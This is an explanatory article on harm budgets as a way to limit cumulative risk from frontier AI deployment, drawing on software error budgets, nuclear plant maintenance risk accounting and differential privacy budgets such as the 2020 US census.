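# Harm budgets: treating acceptable harm from AI deployment as a finite allowance

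## What a harm budget is and how it differs from a risk threshold

A harm budget is a fixed allowance of harm, or of risk of harm, that an activity gradually uses up. When the allowance runs out, a predetermined response follows. The idea predates its use for artificial intelligence (AI). Software companies keep "error budgets" for failures of their services, and nuclear plants, privacy engineers, fisheries and planetary missions have used comparable allowances. In 2026 researchers began to build harm budgets for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A larger question is whether the deployment of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should also have a harm budget.

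Harm is damage to people or to things they value, such as deaths, stolen savings or a power grid out of service. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, measured in lives, dollars or some other unit. Risk is the prospect of harm, described by both its likelihood and its severity. To get the expected harm, we multiply likelihood by severity for each way things could go wrong and add up the results. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected harm of $1 million, the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Most people would not feel the same about those two prospects, and whoever designs a harm budget has to decide whether to treat them alike.

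Deployment means putting a model to use. A company deploys a model when it releases it to the public, but also when it uses an unreleased model for its own research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how the company manages catastrophic risk and covers some "internally deployed" models as well as public ones.

### The four parts of a budget

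Every harm budget has four parts: a size, a charging rule, a window and an exhaustion rule. For example, a restaurant owner who accepts that the staff will break glasses might allow $200 of breakages a month. The $200 is the size. The charging rule is that the owner subtracts the replacement price of each broken glass, and the amount subtracted for one glass is a charge. The window is the month, the period over which charges add up before the budget returns to $200. The exhaustion rule is that the owner switches to plastic tumblers if the money runs out early.

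Each part means little without the others. An allowance of $200 is strict if it has to last a year but lax if it is renewed every day. The charging rule determines which harms count. Under this one, if a guest cuts a hand on a broken glass, only the price of the glass is charged to the budget. Without an exhaustion rule, the owner has only a record of breakages.

If the budget resets each calendar month, the staff can break $200 of glasses on the 31st and another $200 on the 1st without exceeding it. A rolling window covering the last thirty days would count both losses against the same budget, but the owner would have to keep track of when each glass broke. Some budgets never refill, so their window is the whole life of the activity.

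### Thresholds, rate limits and targets

A risk threshold limits the risk of one decision, one system or one moment, and does not involve a running total. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the general form of one: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. A developer can apply that test to a new model without knowing how many models it has already released or how much risk those added, but it would need that information to apply a budget.

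Rate limits look more like budgets because they count over time. But a rate limit caps the pace of an activity, and usually the activity is not itself the harm. An email provider that limits an account to ten messages a minute still lets it send 14,400 a day, and every one of them could be a fraud. A harm budget counts the frauds, or the risk of them, and lets the holder use none of the allowance for three weeks and then most of it in an afternoon. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a harm budget with a one-minute window would amount to a rate limit on harm if a holder who exhausted it only had to wait for the next minute.

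A target is a level that somebody aims for. Missing it may be embarrassing, but doesn't require any set response. Anthropic's policy includes an example, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. This is a published list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it promises to grade its own progress against them. Falling short of a target also means failing to meet it, whereas restaurant staff who break only $50 of glasses have stayed within their $200 budget.

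### Why accumulation matters

Suppose a developer makes twelve releases in a year, and its assessors estimate that each has a 0.1% chance of leading to a severe event. The company's rule is that no release may have more than a 0.2% chance, so all twelve pass, each at half the permitted risk.

The chance that any one release goes by without a severe event is 0.999. If the releases are independent, so that what happens with one does not change the odds for another, the chance that all twelve go by safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.988. What remains is a 1.2% chance of at least one severe event, six times the figure in the company's rule. For n independent occasions that each carry a probability p, the general formula is:

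chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The company has not broken the rule, because the rule sets no limit for the year. It would still have complied if each release had used the full 0.2%, which would have brought the yearly chance to 2.4%. If the same developer had a budget of 1% a year instead of the gate, it could make ten releases, with a combined chance of just under 1%. An eleventh would bring the total to 1.09%, so the exhaustion rule would apply before that release, even though it is no more dangerous than the first.

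The assumption of independence may not hold, because successive models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, and a single flaw could affect all of them. If either every release led to a severe event or none did, the chance of at least one such event in the year would be only 0.1%. However the releases are related, that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1.2%. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the highest possible one, provided that the 0.1% estimate is right.

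The second example has a much smaller probability and many more occasions. Suppose each interaction with an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some serious harm, and people have a billion independent interactions a day. A billion is plausible for the industry as a whole. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. The formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000, or about a 63% chance of at least one such harm on any given day, and the average is one a day. To hold the chance of even one such harm in a whole year to 1%, the risk per interaction would have to fall to about one in 36 trillion.

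Dependence between harms has a different effect at this scale. If somebody finds a trick for getting around a model's safeguards and posts it online, the harms will arrive in clumps. The average stays at one a day, but more days will have none and some will have dozens.

The two examples also show that a budget can count either probabilities or expected numbers of events, and its designer has to specify which. For twelve releases, adding the probabilities of 0.1% gives 1.2%, and the error is too small to matter. Adding a billion charges of one in a billion gives 1, which is the expected number of events that day, not the chance of one. Expected numbers always add exactly, whether or not the occasions are independent, while probabilities have to be combined using the formula.

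### Charging for outcomes and charging for risk

Only harm that somebody has observed reduces the restaurant's budget. A glass that rolls off the bar and lands unbroken on the carpet doesn't reduce it, however careless the waiter was.

A budget that measures risk shrinks by the estimated probability of harm, or by the expected loss, whether or not any harm follows. For example, a person might allow themselves fourteen units of alcohol a week and stop when they reach that limit. Each drink counts as soon as they drink it, although any illness it contributes to would appear decades later, if at all. The units roughly measure the risk, and the drinker relies on someone else's estimate of how much risk a unit carries.

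The difference between the two methods depends on how rare the harm is. If the developer with twelve releases charged its budget on outcomes, there would be a 98.8% chance of no charges by the end of the year. If it charged the budget on risk, the year's charges would total 1.2%. In the example with a billion daily interactions, a budget charged on outcomes would take about 365 charges a year, enough to check whether the one-in-a-billion estimate was right.

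The twelve releases offer no such check. If the assessors were wrong by a factor of ten, and the true chance was 1% for each release, the chance of a severe event during the year would be 11%, not 1.2%. Yet there would still be an 89% chance of a year without one, after which the developer's accounts would show no problem.

### What frontier developers use now

Most published frontier AI safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless its developer adds new protections. The developer tests the model for that ability and, if the model has it or is close to having it, must put stronger safeguards in place before continuing development or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the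 twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Law and official guidance take a similar approach. According to METR, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define risk tiers by what models can do, and optionally add estimates of the risk itself, while California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities.

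Several companies have revised their frameworks since that survey, but capability thresholds remain. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Google DeepMind (2025) based its framework on Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the phrase "critical risk threshold", but Meta defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying out a threat scenario and includes no figure in them for how likely the catastrophe is.

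OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is an example of what happens when a model crosses a risk threshold. The company still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), though it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the document. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI judged Astra to be the first model to meet this standard. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it concluded that these now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

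That judgement concerned one model and its safeguards. A capability test gives the same result whether ten thousand or a hundred million people will use the model, and however many models the developer has already released that year. Some thresholds do take account of use. Anthropic's table has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

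Developers prefer capability thresholds partly because they are easier to check. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A harm budget measured in risk would require the same difficult risk estimates for every release.

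Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall risk from all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Each report covers the risk as of a particular date. The main sections of the policy don't set a fixed total from which the risk in each report is subtracted.

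## Error budgets in software operations

People who run large online services keep an error budget, a fixed total that they subtract from as ordinary errors occur, such as a page failing to load or a message not sending. The practice comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's approach to keeping its services running. Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who coined the term SRE, describes it in Google's *In Conversation* as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function". Much of the work is writing software to do jobs that people used to do by hand.

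Decisions in SRE start from a service level objective (SLO), which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for the reliability of a service. Operators choose something to measure, usually the share of requests that succeed, and set the level it should reach over a stated period. The error budget is the remainder:

error budget = 1 − SLO

A service level objective (SLO) of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. The service can fail 1,000 of them and still meet its objective, so its budget for that four-week window is 1,000 errors. Operators subtract one from the budget for each request that actually fails.

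### Burn rate

A thousand errors might last the whole four weeks or run out in an hour. To tell which is likelier, operators calculate a burn rate, the current error rate divided by the rate that the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the window. If traffic is steady:

time to exhaustion = window ÷ burn rate

Suppose the SLO is 99.9% over 30 days, and a bad release makes 1% of requests fail. The burn rate is 1% ÷ 0.1%, or 10, so a full budget lasts three days. If every request fails, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

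Engineers use burn rates to decide when to page someone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains that with a simpler alarm, which goes off whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes, an engineer could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the SLO. Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If the service uses 10% in three days, the response can wait until the next working day.

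### Google's example policy

Thurgood's policy covers an example service, a multiplayer mobile game. The team updates the server software daily and the app weekly. These releases go ahead as long as the service meets its SLO. If the service has exceeded its error budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until it is back within its SLO. Security fixes and fixes for top-priority bugs are exempt. The game stays online during a halt, whereas halting an AI deployment might mean withdrawing a model that people already use.

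The cause of the overspending determines what the team works on next. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget, or if a postmortem (a written analysis of an outage) reveals a way to make the service less dependent on another system. It must also do so if miscategorized errors were not counted but would have pushed the service over its budget.

The team may keep working on new features instead of doing reliability work if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or a service belonging to another team that has already frozen its releases. The same applies if the errors came from users outside the scope of the SLO, such as security testers, or if miscategorised errors used up budget without affecting anyone. The policy doesn't exempt the team from the release halt in these cases, so as written, the team can build new features but can't release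 them.

If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, here more than 200 failed requests, the team must conduct a postmortem that includes at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. At average traffic, a complete outage would reach that threshold in about eight minutes. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must make it a top priority in the next quarter's plan. The chief technology officer (CTO) resolves disagreements about the calculation or the required response.

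Thurgood writes that the policy is meant to give teams permission to focus on reliability when the data show they should, not to punish them for missing an SLO.

The policy uses a rolling four-week window. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, point out another problem with calendar months. A team that exceeds its budget on the 1st can't release for the rest of the month, while one that exceeds it on the 28th may not have to stop at all, because its next release falls in the new month. With a rolling window, the team gets budget back as bad days drop out of the count. Suppose a service is 20 minutes over its 30-day budget, and its oldest losses are 15 minutes on one day and five minutes on the next. Once both days drop out, the service is no longer over budget, provided nothing else breaks. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site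 Reliability Engineering*, recommend a whole number of weeks, so that every window has the same number of weekends.

Some policies let releases continue after the error budget is exhausted, so two services can have the same budget but very different rules for what happens when it runs out. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through hypothetical incidents under a policy based on one Google team's. In one, half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses about 70% of a 30-day budget. Routine errors normally use another 50%, so the budget is exhausted. The operators still let releases continue if they have found the cause and think it unlikely to recur. They block releases only when the budget is exhausted and the cause remains unknown.

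### Why operators allow errors at all

An SLO of 100% would leave no budget, and Google's engineers regard it as the wrong target. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, an incremental improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Users often can't tell the difference, because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. In the chapter's example, a service with $1 million in revenue would gain 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, by raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

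The other reason is that changes cause failures, including roughly 70% of outages according to Thurgood. A team that wanted no errors would have to stop improving its product, and it would still have hardware failures.

Google sometimes treats too much reliability as a problem. McCoy and Forsgren describe Chubby, an internal service that helps other systems coordinate. It failed so rarely that other teams built systems that could not work without it, so its occasional outages spread to users. Google's engineers now deliberately take Chubby down in any quarter when real failures have not used up its allowance. That reasoning does not apply to a budget for injuries or thefts, because an unused allowance there just means less harm.

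The budget also helps settle a dispute between developers and operators. Companies tend to judge developers on how quickly they release features and operators on how reliably the service runs, so developers want more releases and operators want fewer. Before error budgets, the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. With a shared budget, both groups agree on a number in advance, and a monitoring system measures how much of it has been used. When little budget remains, developers have their own reason to test more carefully, since another outage would delay their next launch. Google notes that this works only if operators have the authority to stop launches. The two groups can also agree to loosen the SLO if it slows development too much, so the people who spend the budget help decide its size.

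### How the practice fares

Estimates of how many companies use SLOs depend heavily on the survey's respondents and questions. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals for a report that Google produced with the publisher O'Reilly, and 46% said they used SLOs. Of those users, 54% did not review their objectives regularly, and 12% set their strictest objective at 100%, which leaves no error budget. The survey had no questions about error budgets.

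More recent figures come from companies that sell monitoring software. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 24% of respondents said their teams actively used SLOs or similar budgets to detect or limit slowdowns. Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 919 IT leaders and managers at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million and put SLO usage in that group at 89%. None of these figures shows whether budgets reduce outages.

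McCoy and Forsgren offer two case studies of companies that Google helped to adopt error budgets. Schlumberger, an oil services company, freezes new features for 30 days when a service exhausts its budget or comes close. At Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, a single outage used 600% of the 30-day budget, the equivalent of more than two hours of downtime. The lead engineer used the budget reports to persuade management to pay for a redesign, and that kind of outage did not recur in the following quarter. These are anecdotes with no comparison group, and the Evernote engineer might have persuaded management with a record of long outages alone.

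#### Changes that pile up

Developers often keep writing code during a freeze, then release it all at once. Hilton and colleagues expect unusually many failures in the week after Google freezes a service over Black Friday or New Year. They give no figures, so this evidence is also anecdotal, though the UK's Ministry of Justice also describes releasing a batch of changes straight after a freeze as high risk in its technical guidance. These freezes happen on fixed dates, but a freeze triggered by an exhausted error budget could cause the same pile-up. Hilton and colleagues recommend using the freeze to work on reliability.

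A freeze also stops many harmless changes. At Amazon's Prime Video, freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). The researchers trained a model to identify the risky ones. On held-out data from 2024, about 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it caught about 79% of the risky changes. As of July 2026, the team had not yet tested it during a live event.

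Meta has used selective freezes for longer. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), release engineers at Meta first decided what to freeze, then individual engineers did, and later experts chose which parts of the code to freeze. Meta also developed a score that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, and at first used it to let low-risk changes through during freezes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a company combined such a score with an error budget, observed failures would trigger the freeze and estimated risk would determine which changes it stopped.

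#### Overrides and exceptions

Product managers sometimes want to release a feature before a freeze ends. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving them a few "silver bullets", each of which lets them release one critical feature during the freeze. To discourage casual use, the company treats each silver bullet used as a failure and conducts a postmortem.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, has a gentler policy. *Engineering Error Budgets*, a page in its public handbook, sets a budget of 20 minutes per 28 days. A team that overspends has to put reliability ahead of new features, and it may face extra restrictions, but only after three consecutive months of overspending. Teams can get temporary exceptions, for instance to pursue a significant business goal, if a product director and an infrastructure manager approve. The handbook lists one group with a temporary target of 99.79%, which allows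 it about 85 minutes.

#### Errors in the wrong category

Even a failed web request can be hard to attribute to the right team. GitLab assigns errors to teams according to the feature involved, so a database failure that affects the whole site can use up the budgets of teams that did not cause it. Teams can ask for a manual adjustment if the effect is large. If more than five groups exceed their budgets in a month, engineers investigate before they issue the report. Disputes over what counts as harm from AI are likely to be harder to resolve, since a failed request at least produces an error code.

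Evernote had the opposite problem, because its budget missed real failures. It measured availability with an outside program that contacted the service every minute and needed at least 75 seconds to register a failure. When the service repeatedly went down and came back, users could suffer a major outage while the budget hardly changed. Evernote noticed that outages it considered small could bring thousands of complaints on Twitter, while some it considered serious brought only a few. It later switched to counting real users' requests.

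### Where error budgets work

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, small, quickly detected, similar to one another and recoverable. Most failed web requests meet all five conditions. The method works less well when any of them is missing.

When failures are rare, their count is a poor measure of reliability. A service that receives ten requests an hour handles about 7,200 in 30 days, and an SLO of 99.9% allows it seven failures. Google calculates that one failed request uses 13.9% of the budget, even if the cause was trivial. Operators can generate artificial requests to get more data, but these may succeed while real users' requests fail.

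A single failure also has to be small compared with the budget, or there will be no time to react. With a monthly SLO of 99.999%, a complete outage exhausts the budget in 26 seconds, probably before anyone receives an alert. Google advises making a complete outage very unlikely by design, for example by giving a new release to 1% of users first. If the release fails for all of those users, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

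Some dangers produce no errors until it is too late. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe a 2021 outage that began with a program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service can use. Working from incorrect data, the program calculated too small an allowance for a critical service. As a precaution, the system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it alerted nobody. No requests failed during those weeks, so there was nothing to charge to an error budget. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

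Adding up failures makes sense only if they are roughly alike. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Each fault might count as one bad request, but Google's engineers would keep the service running while they fixed the pictures, and might shut it down entirely to deal with the leak.

The leak of a private address is also irreversible, whereas a user can reload a page that fails. The engineers writing for USENIX say that Google's products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, which call for "error budgets of zero". Jeffrey Snover, a Google engineer, makes the same point about data privacy and integrity in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. If a budget of zero is charged on outcomes, the halt comes only after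 a loss has occurred.

For these cases, Google has adopted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method inspired by Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers start with a loss they want to avoid, work out which conditions could lead to it, and change the system to prevent those conditions. The USENIX article reports that they have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios this way, and that each analysis takes some weeks of engineering work.

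## Budgets for calculated risk in nuclear plants and data privacy

Nuclear plant operators keep a budget for the extra chance of an accident while safety equipment is out of service. Organisations that publish statistics keep a similar budget for the chance of revealing something about a person. Both budgets run down even if nothing goes wrong, whereas an error budget shrinks only when something fails. An error budget is no use to a nuclear plant, because the failure that matters most is a melted reactor core. NASA has similarly budgeted the probability of contaminating Mars, and some recent systems for AI agents count an action against a budget before the agent carries it out.

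### How a repair becomes a charge

US nuclear plants do much of their maintenance while the reactor is running. Most safety systems have spares, so a plant with two emergency pumps can take one apart and rely on the other. An accident while one pump is out of service would be more likely to damage the core, and a federal regulation, the Maintenance Rule, requires plants to assess that added risk before starting work.

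They do so with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways an accident could unfold. It covers events that could start an accident, such as losing outside power, and the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would let it get worse. Engineers estimate the probability of each basic failure largely from plant and industry records. When a pump goes out of service, staff enter this in the plant's software, which sets the probability of the pump failing to 1 and recalculates the risk.

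Suppose either of two pumps can cool the core, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one emergency out of 10,000. When one pump is out for repair, cooling fails in one emergency out of 100. The plant's overall risk rises by less than this factor of 100, because the pumps matter in only some accidents.

Core damage means significant melting of the fuel, according to Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the number of such events per year that the model predicts, on average, for a plant in a given condition. The charge for an outage is the incremental core damage probability (ICDP):

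ICDP = (CDF during the outage − baseline CDF) × length of the outage in years

The baseline is the frequency when all the equipment in the model is available. *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that NRC inspectors check this because a baseline that already included some maintenance would make every charge look too small.

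For example, a plant might have a baseline core damage frequency of 1 × 10^-5 a year, or one event in 100,000 years. With a certain pump out of service, the frequency rises to 2.5 × 10^-4, or one in 4,000 years. The increase is 2.4 × 10^-4 a year, so each day without the pump adds about 6.6 × 10^-7 to the probability of core damage. The added probability reaches 10^-6 (one in a million) after about 1.5 days. After about 15 days it reaches 10^-5 (one in 100,000), as much risk as a year of running with everything in working order.

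### What happens at each limit

A plant's licence limits how long its safety equipment can be out of service. The usual limit is a fixed completion time, such as seven days. Plants with NRC approval can calculate a longer limit, called the risk-informed completion time. The conditions for doing so appear in NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for those approvals.

At an ICDP of 10^-6, the plant must take risk management actions. It might work on the repair around the clock, postpone other jobs or keep people away from the remaining pump. At 10^-5, the time allowed for the repair ends, and the plant must follow the shutdown requirements in its licence. In the template's example, it has 6 hours to reach one shutdown state and 36 hours to reach a second. The count starts when the pump goes out of service, so the plant in the example has about 15 days in total, including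 the usual seven.

Several fixed limits apply in addition to this budget. No completion time can exceed 30 days, whatever the calculated value. A component that raised the frequency by only 2 × 10^-5 a year would take six months to reach 10^-5, so the 30-day limit would apply long before then. A plant can't use a calculated time if the system has lost its safety function, for instance because both pumps are broken. It also may not voluntarily enter a condition in which the frequency exceeds 10^-3 a year, even though an hour in that condition would use only about 1% of the budget.

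The plant has to recalculate if something else breaks. Suppose the pump has been out for five days when a second component fails, and the frequency rises to 6 × 10^-4 a year. The first five days have used 3.3 × 10^-6 of the budget. The remaining 6.7 × 10^-6 lasts about four days at the new rate, so the plant has about nine days in all instead of 15.

Charges add up over time, but the charge for several pieces of equipment being out at once isn't simply the sum of their separate charges. Losing two pumps that back each other up at the same time is far worse than losing each in turn, so the model has to evaluate the whole combination. If one pump failed because of a manufacturing defect, the other may have the same defect. Until the plant has ruled this out, it must either allow for it in the calculation or take extra precautions.

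### From instantaneous to cumulative risk

Plants have traditionally managed maintenance using instantaneous risk, the core damage frequency at a given moment, and displayed that risk as a colour. In one set of thresholds that Weglian describes, yellow starts at twice the baseline, orange at 10 times and red at 20 times.

By this measure, taking the example's pump out of service for two hours would turn the plant red, because the frequency would be 25 times the baseline, but the charge would be only 5.5 × 10^-8. If taking out a less important component raised the frequency by half, the plant would stay green. Over 90 days, though, that outage would incur a charge of 1.2 × 10^-6, which is more than 20 times the pump's and enough to require risk management actions.

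EPRI's *Application of Colors as Risk Metrics* (2018) draws on interviews at seven US utilities. One utility gave almost exactly this reason for changing its method. Its managers had paid too much attention to short periods of high risk, while equipment with a small effect on risk could stay out of service for a long time. Three of the seven already used cumulative risk as their main measure. Another utility said that instantaneous limits had worked well for 20 years, though it watched long outages separately.

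Another drawback, Weglian points out, is that thresholds set as multiples of the baseline become stricter when a plant gets safer. Suppose a job adds 8 × 10^-6 a year to a baseline of 1 × 10^-5. The total is 1.8 times the baseline, so the plant stays green. If the owner then halves the baseline by installing better equipment, the same job brings the total to 2.6 times the new baseline, and the plant turns yellow even though the job's ICDP is unchanged.

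By July 2026, most US utilities were moving to cumulative thresholds, according to Weglian. One reason is that risk-informed completion times already require a plant to calculate ICDP. The ceiling of 10^-3 a year still limits instantaneous risk.

### When the total returns to zero

A cumulative total has to be reset at some point, or every plant would eventually reach its limit. For everyday maintenance, Weglian mentions resetting it every week, to match the plant's work schedule, or whenever the risk falls close enough to the baseline.

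A weekly reset could hide a lot of risk. A plant that used 9 × 10^-7 every week would never reach the action level of 10^-6, but over a year it would accumulate 4.7 × 10^-5. That is nearly five times the amount that would force a shutdown if it built up within a single completion time.

The rule for risk-informed completion times is stricter. Under EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), a draft of the industry's guidance, the total can return to zero only when no equipment covered by the scheme is still past its fixed completion time. A plant with two overdue repairs therefore can't finish one and start again with a full budget for the other. But once it has finished both, the next outage starts from zero, so two outages a month apart could each use 9 × 10^-6 and stay within the limit.

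A second limit, which covers a longer period, is meant to catch this. The NRC template requires plants to periodically assess the combined effect of their extended completion times and show that it adds less than 10^-5 a year to the core damage frequency. NRC inspectors check that plants track this risk over 52 weeks. The two outages above would total 1.8 × 10^-5, so the plant could fail the test.

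This longer account includes only the time beyond the fixed limits. If the pump in the example is back after six days, under a seven-day limit, none of its 3.9 × 10^-6 counts. Overspending also brings a milder response than exhausting a single completion time, after which a plant has to shut down within hours. The EPRI draft calls for corrective action "as appropriate" and allows up to two refuelling cycles between assessments, typically three or four years.

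Some utilities tried holding managers to a yearly risk total, but EPRI found that the practice seemed to be declining. One utility objected that staff might delay maintenance to improve their score, which would keep equipment available now but make it less reliable later. Another dropped the measure because it was less useful than other indicators. Bad weather or a random breakdown can also raise the total without any poor work by staff. One plant kept its running total and compared it with the average that the model predicted for the operating cycle. When the total got high, staff looked harder for ways to reduce risk. These accounts come from individual utilities and don't establish which approach produces fewer accidents.

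### Mistakes in the charge

A plant calculates how much risk to count against its own budget, and a large amount can force it to shut down. Managers' dislike of yellow and orange ratings has also affected the calculations. At one utility in the EPRI interviews, staff sometimes added precautions so that they could classify a yellow job as green. Another had refined its models to remove cautious assumptions that made some jobs look riskier. Both changes may have been justified, but plants have less reason to look for assumptions that make a job seem too safe.

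The model can also stop matching the plant. NRC staff visited eight facilities that had volunteered to show how they kept their models up to date. The staff judged the programmes generally sufficient but found possible gaps. One plant had connected two pump rooms to a common drain, and its model did not include the failure of valves meant to stop a flood in one room from reaching the other. Another had last updated its failure data in 2016. The plants agreed to evaluate these potential problems, which were not violations.

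NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) describes how inspectors judge the seriousness of an undercount. They calculate a "risk deficit", the correct risk figure minus the plant's. If the plant took no precautions, a deficit above 10^-7 leads to a green finding, the least serious. Each tenfold increase raises the finding by one colour, to white, yellow and then red. Precautions can make the finding less serious.

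A companion document, NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), works through invented cases. In one, a plant calculates a charge of 10^-6 and carries on as normal, but its calculation omits a cooling system that is out of service for 12 days. The correct charge is 2.09 × 10^-6, so the deficit is 1.09 × 10^-6 and the finding is white. In another, the plant overlooks battery maintenance and cranes working near its connection to the grid, and the job takes 18 hours longer than planned. The correct charge is about eight times what the plant calculated.

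Inspectors can find errors like these by comparing the model with the plant. As with the developer's twelve releases, though, accidents are too rare for them to check the final probability. A hundred reactors with the example's baseline would average one core damage event in a thousand years.

### Privacy loss

Publishing statistics can use up people's privacy a little at a time. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 50 employees, then publishes it again after one of them leaves. If nobody else's pay has changed, anyone can use the two averages to work out what that person earned, though neither average reveals it alone.

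Differential privacy limits what published results can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise to them. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take two versions of a data set, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method M for producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

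P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. Including a person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that the record is in the data. After seeing a result with an ε of 0.1, they can be at most 52.5% sure that it is. With an ε of 1 the maximum is 73%, and with an ε of 5 it is more than 99%.

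A hospital could meet this definition when reporting how many of its patients have a disease by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. The count would typically be off by about ten patients at an ε of 0.1 and by about one at an ε of 1, so a query that uses less of the privacy budget gets a less accurate answer.

#### Adding up the losses

If the hospital answered the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, an analyst could average the answers and remove most of it. The hospital therefore needs a limit on the total loss. One answer can multiply the analyst's odds by at most e^ε₁ and the next by at most e^ε₂, so together they can multiply them by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This is basic composition:

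total privacy loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

With a budget of 1, the hospital can answer ten questions at 0.1 each, and then it has to stop. The bound holds even if the questions overlap or the analyst chooses each one after seeing the previous answers, as long as the hospital adds fresh noise to each answer.

The sum assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible and that they all point the same way. Usually some of the noise is misleading, so the answers partly cancel out. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010) to prove a result now called advanced composition. For k answers with a loss of ε each, the total is at most:

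ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Advanced composition requires a small allowance, δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds its bound. For a thousand answers at an ε of 0.01, basic composition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition with a δ of one in a million gives about 1.8. The hospital reveals the same amount either way, but it can prove a tighter limit, so the same budget covers more questions. With only a few answers, basic composition can give the better bound. For ten answers at an ε of 0.1, it gives 1, compared with about 1.8 from advanced composition.

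### How the 2020 census spent its budget

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. In June 2021 it set a total ε of 19.61 for the population data that states use to redraw their electoral districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. The bureau had earlier released test data with totals of 4.5 and 12.2, and it raised the total after data users asked for more accuracy. It chose the final figure by weighing accuracy against privacy and did not work out how much harm from disclosure would be acceptable.

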